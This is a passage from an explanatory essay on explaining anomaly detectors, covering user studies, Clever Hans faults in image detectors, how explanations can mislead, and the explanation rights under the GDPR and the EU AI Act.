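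The follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), also used three professional analysts but made the task more like their normal work. It found no evidence that adding explanations to the data and score improved the analysts' decisions. With so few analysts, neither study can rule out a modest benefit. The model had learned from labelled fraud, so the results apply only indirectly to detectors trained without labels.

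*ContextBuddy* (2025) applies a similar approach to intrusion alerts. It compares the accuracy and speed of people working alone, with one round of AI help, and with repeated help. The help combines AI guidance with SHAP explanations, so the comparison can't show how much the explanations contribute.

None of these experiments showed analysts the terms that add up to the anomaly score in a readable tabular detector such as ECOD. It is unknown whether those terms lead to better decisions than SHAP explanations do.

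### Detectors that are right for the wrong reason

Explanations can also help developers check a detector before anyone relies on its alerts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues checked three detectors for the fault named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended gestures. The detectors were an autoencoder, a deep one-class network and kernel density estimation, which scores an image by its distance from the training images. They were tested on altered handwritten digits and photographs of defective products, for which the location of each anomaly was known.

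They explained each detector by passing its score back to the pixels, then calculated

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the ROC-AUC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heat map and the marked defect, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table shows one of the worst product categories for each detector.

| Detector and product | ROC-AUC | Explanation accuracy | Real defect | What the heat map highlighted |
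|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, wood | 0.947 | 0.321 | Small holes | The wood's stripes |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 0.950 | 0.259 | Contamination in the centre | Fine details near the edge |
| Deep one-class, zipper | 0.924 | 0.175 | An open zipper | The edge of the fabric |

The researchers attribute these faults mainly to the structure of the detectors, so more training data would not remove them. In images with many pixels, for example, kernel density estimation behaves almost like a measure of distance from the average image, so stripes that differ from the average affect the score more than a few small holes do. Averaging the three detectors' scores reduced the Clever Hans effect, but the combined ROC-AUC was slightly lower than the deep network's.

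A high Clever Hans score doesn't prove that a detector used the wrong pixels. If a heat map highlights a quarter of the defect evenly and nothing else, its cosine similarity is only 0.5, although every highlighted pixel is relevant. For the autoencoder, the method divides the score according to the squared residuals. A defect in one place can cause residuals elsewhere, as the broken thermometer did, so the details near the bottle's edge may not have caused the error.

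A later study provides stronger evidence because it changed the images and measured the effect. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined D2Neighbors, a detector that scores a product image by its distance from the most similar normal images. Its F-score was above 0.9 for each of five products.

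1. Ordinary heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but also some of the background.
2. The researchers added a step that converts each image into frequencies and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets the explanation divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. It showed that the background contributions came mainly from high frequencies, meaning very fine detail.
3. They predicted that the detector would fail if this detail disappeared, and tested this by switching to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths them.
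4. They then blurred every image before scoring, so that the detector could not use the fine detail.

| F-score | Original shrinking method | Better method | Better method, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With the better method, the share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. The change had lowered the anomaly scores, so a new alert threshold might have recovered some of the lost detections, but a factory would first have to notice the problem, which did not show up in the original test data.

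This result counts in favour of post-hoc explanation. It is also a warning about readable detectors, because D2Neighbors is a form of nearest-neighbour search. Its distances are simple sums, but each has 150,528 terms, one for each colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image. A person could check any of these terms and still not see the pattern that the frequencies revealed.

Detectors built on pretrained networks can inherit such faults. Kauffmann and colleagues found that a network pretrained on medical images treated two chest X-rays of COVID patients as similar because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on this network was 88.6% accurate but wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID in the more varied of two image collections.

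Explanations also don't need to be as reliable for an audit as for a single decision. An auditor can look for a pattern across thousands of explanations and then test it by changing the data, so a few wrong ones do little harm, even if users can't tell which post-hoc explanations are wrong, as Rudin objects. If the explanations for a bank's fraud alerts kept naming the software version of the shop's terminal, a team could remove that feature and see which alerts disappeared. With ECOD, the team could find the pattern by adding up the terms for each feature, without a separate explanation method.

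### Explanations that mislead

People who control a model can manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide what it relies on. Interpretable detectors make such manipulation harder. In PyOD's ECOD, for example, the anomaly score is the sum of one term per feature, so an auditor with the same data can recalculate the terms and would notice a false one.

The auditor still has to examine the features. Suppose a bank's detector uses customers' country of birth, and one customer's value has a tail share of 0.002, which adds 6.21 to the score. The bank removes this feature but keeps three closely related ones, such as phone prefix and preferred language. If the customer has a tail share of 0.126 on each, the three add 2.07 each, or 6.21 in total, so the score stays the same. The graph now shows three short bars instead of a tall one, and none is labelled country of birth. Every term is correct, and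 the bank may not have intended the effect.

A readable formula also doesn't protect people if the company uses a different one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment the operator had used.

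Equal weighting is about as readable as a scoring rule can be, but the customer could not check whether the agency had applied it. A court-appointed expert recommended giving her the formula, her own values, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. ECOD has a similar problem, because a customer can add up the terms of a score but needs other customers' data to check a tail share.

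### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act contain separate rights to explanation, which apply to different decisions. Papers on explainable AI often cite these as a single "right to explanation".

| Provision | Decisions covered | What people can ask for | In application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Since May 2018 |
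| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Such decisions, when they rest on a contract or consent | Human intervention, and a chance to give their view and contest the decision | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes them | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

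In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions. It reasoned that people can't contest such a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Article 22, which papers often cite, does not mention an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself.

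The ruling requires a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A court may accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. Companies can't use a system's complexity as a reason not to explain it. If they believe an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, they must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

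According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2 (critical infrastructure). It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 requires them to be "clear and meaningful" but does not mention challenging a decision.

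In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page postpones only parts of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

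Many anomaly detectors fall outside both laws' explanation rights. For example, a detector that monitors a steel mill makes no decisions about people. Annex III includes credit scoring but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so Article 86 probably does not cover a bank's fraud detector. The GDPR could apply if the detector blocks a customer's card without human involvement and the effect is serious enough. It might still apply if an investigator is involved. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

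### Whether either kind of explanation would comply

Neither law requires an inherently interpretable detector or forbids post-hoc explanations. An interpretable detector makes it easier to describe the procedure actually applied, because the explanation can come directly from the calculation. But a customer who received ECOD's logarithms would have a complex formula, which the court considers insufficient, and a list of 1,431 vine-copula pairs would not be concise.

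SHAP values are shorter, but they show how the score differs from a baseline score and do not describe the procedure. A bank that used an autoencoder would probably also have to explain in plain words that it compares each payment with what would be expected from normal payments. It would have to choose the baseline carefully. In the thermometer example, Shapley values could attribute the anomaly entirely to the working thermometers, and a customer who received such an explanation might contest the wrong thing.

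Either kind of detector can be used to give the explanation the court suggested, which is how different data would have changed the result. In the ECOD example, a payment scored 8.11, of which 6.21 came from its amount, the second highest among 1,000 payments. If the alert threshold were 7, the payment would not have triggered an alert with the seventh-highest amount, because its score would have been 6.86. The bank could tell the customer that amount in euros, without mentioning logarithms.

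With an autoencoder, the bank could lower the amount step by step and rescore the payment until the alert disappeared. This would give an exact answer for that detector without SHAP or a baseline. But the bank would have to change the fee to match, because a lower amount with the original fee might look anomalous for a new reason.

Article 86 would require more, because it concerns the whole decision. Suppose a lender's detector flags a loan application, and an employee rejects it after finding a forged payslip. The applicant would be entitled to know that the detector triggered the check and that the payslip was the reason for the rejection, but even a faithful feature attribution would explain only the alert.
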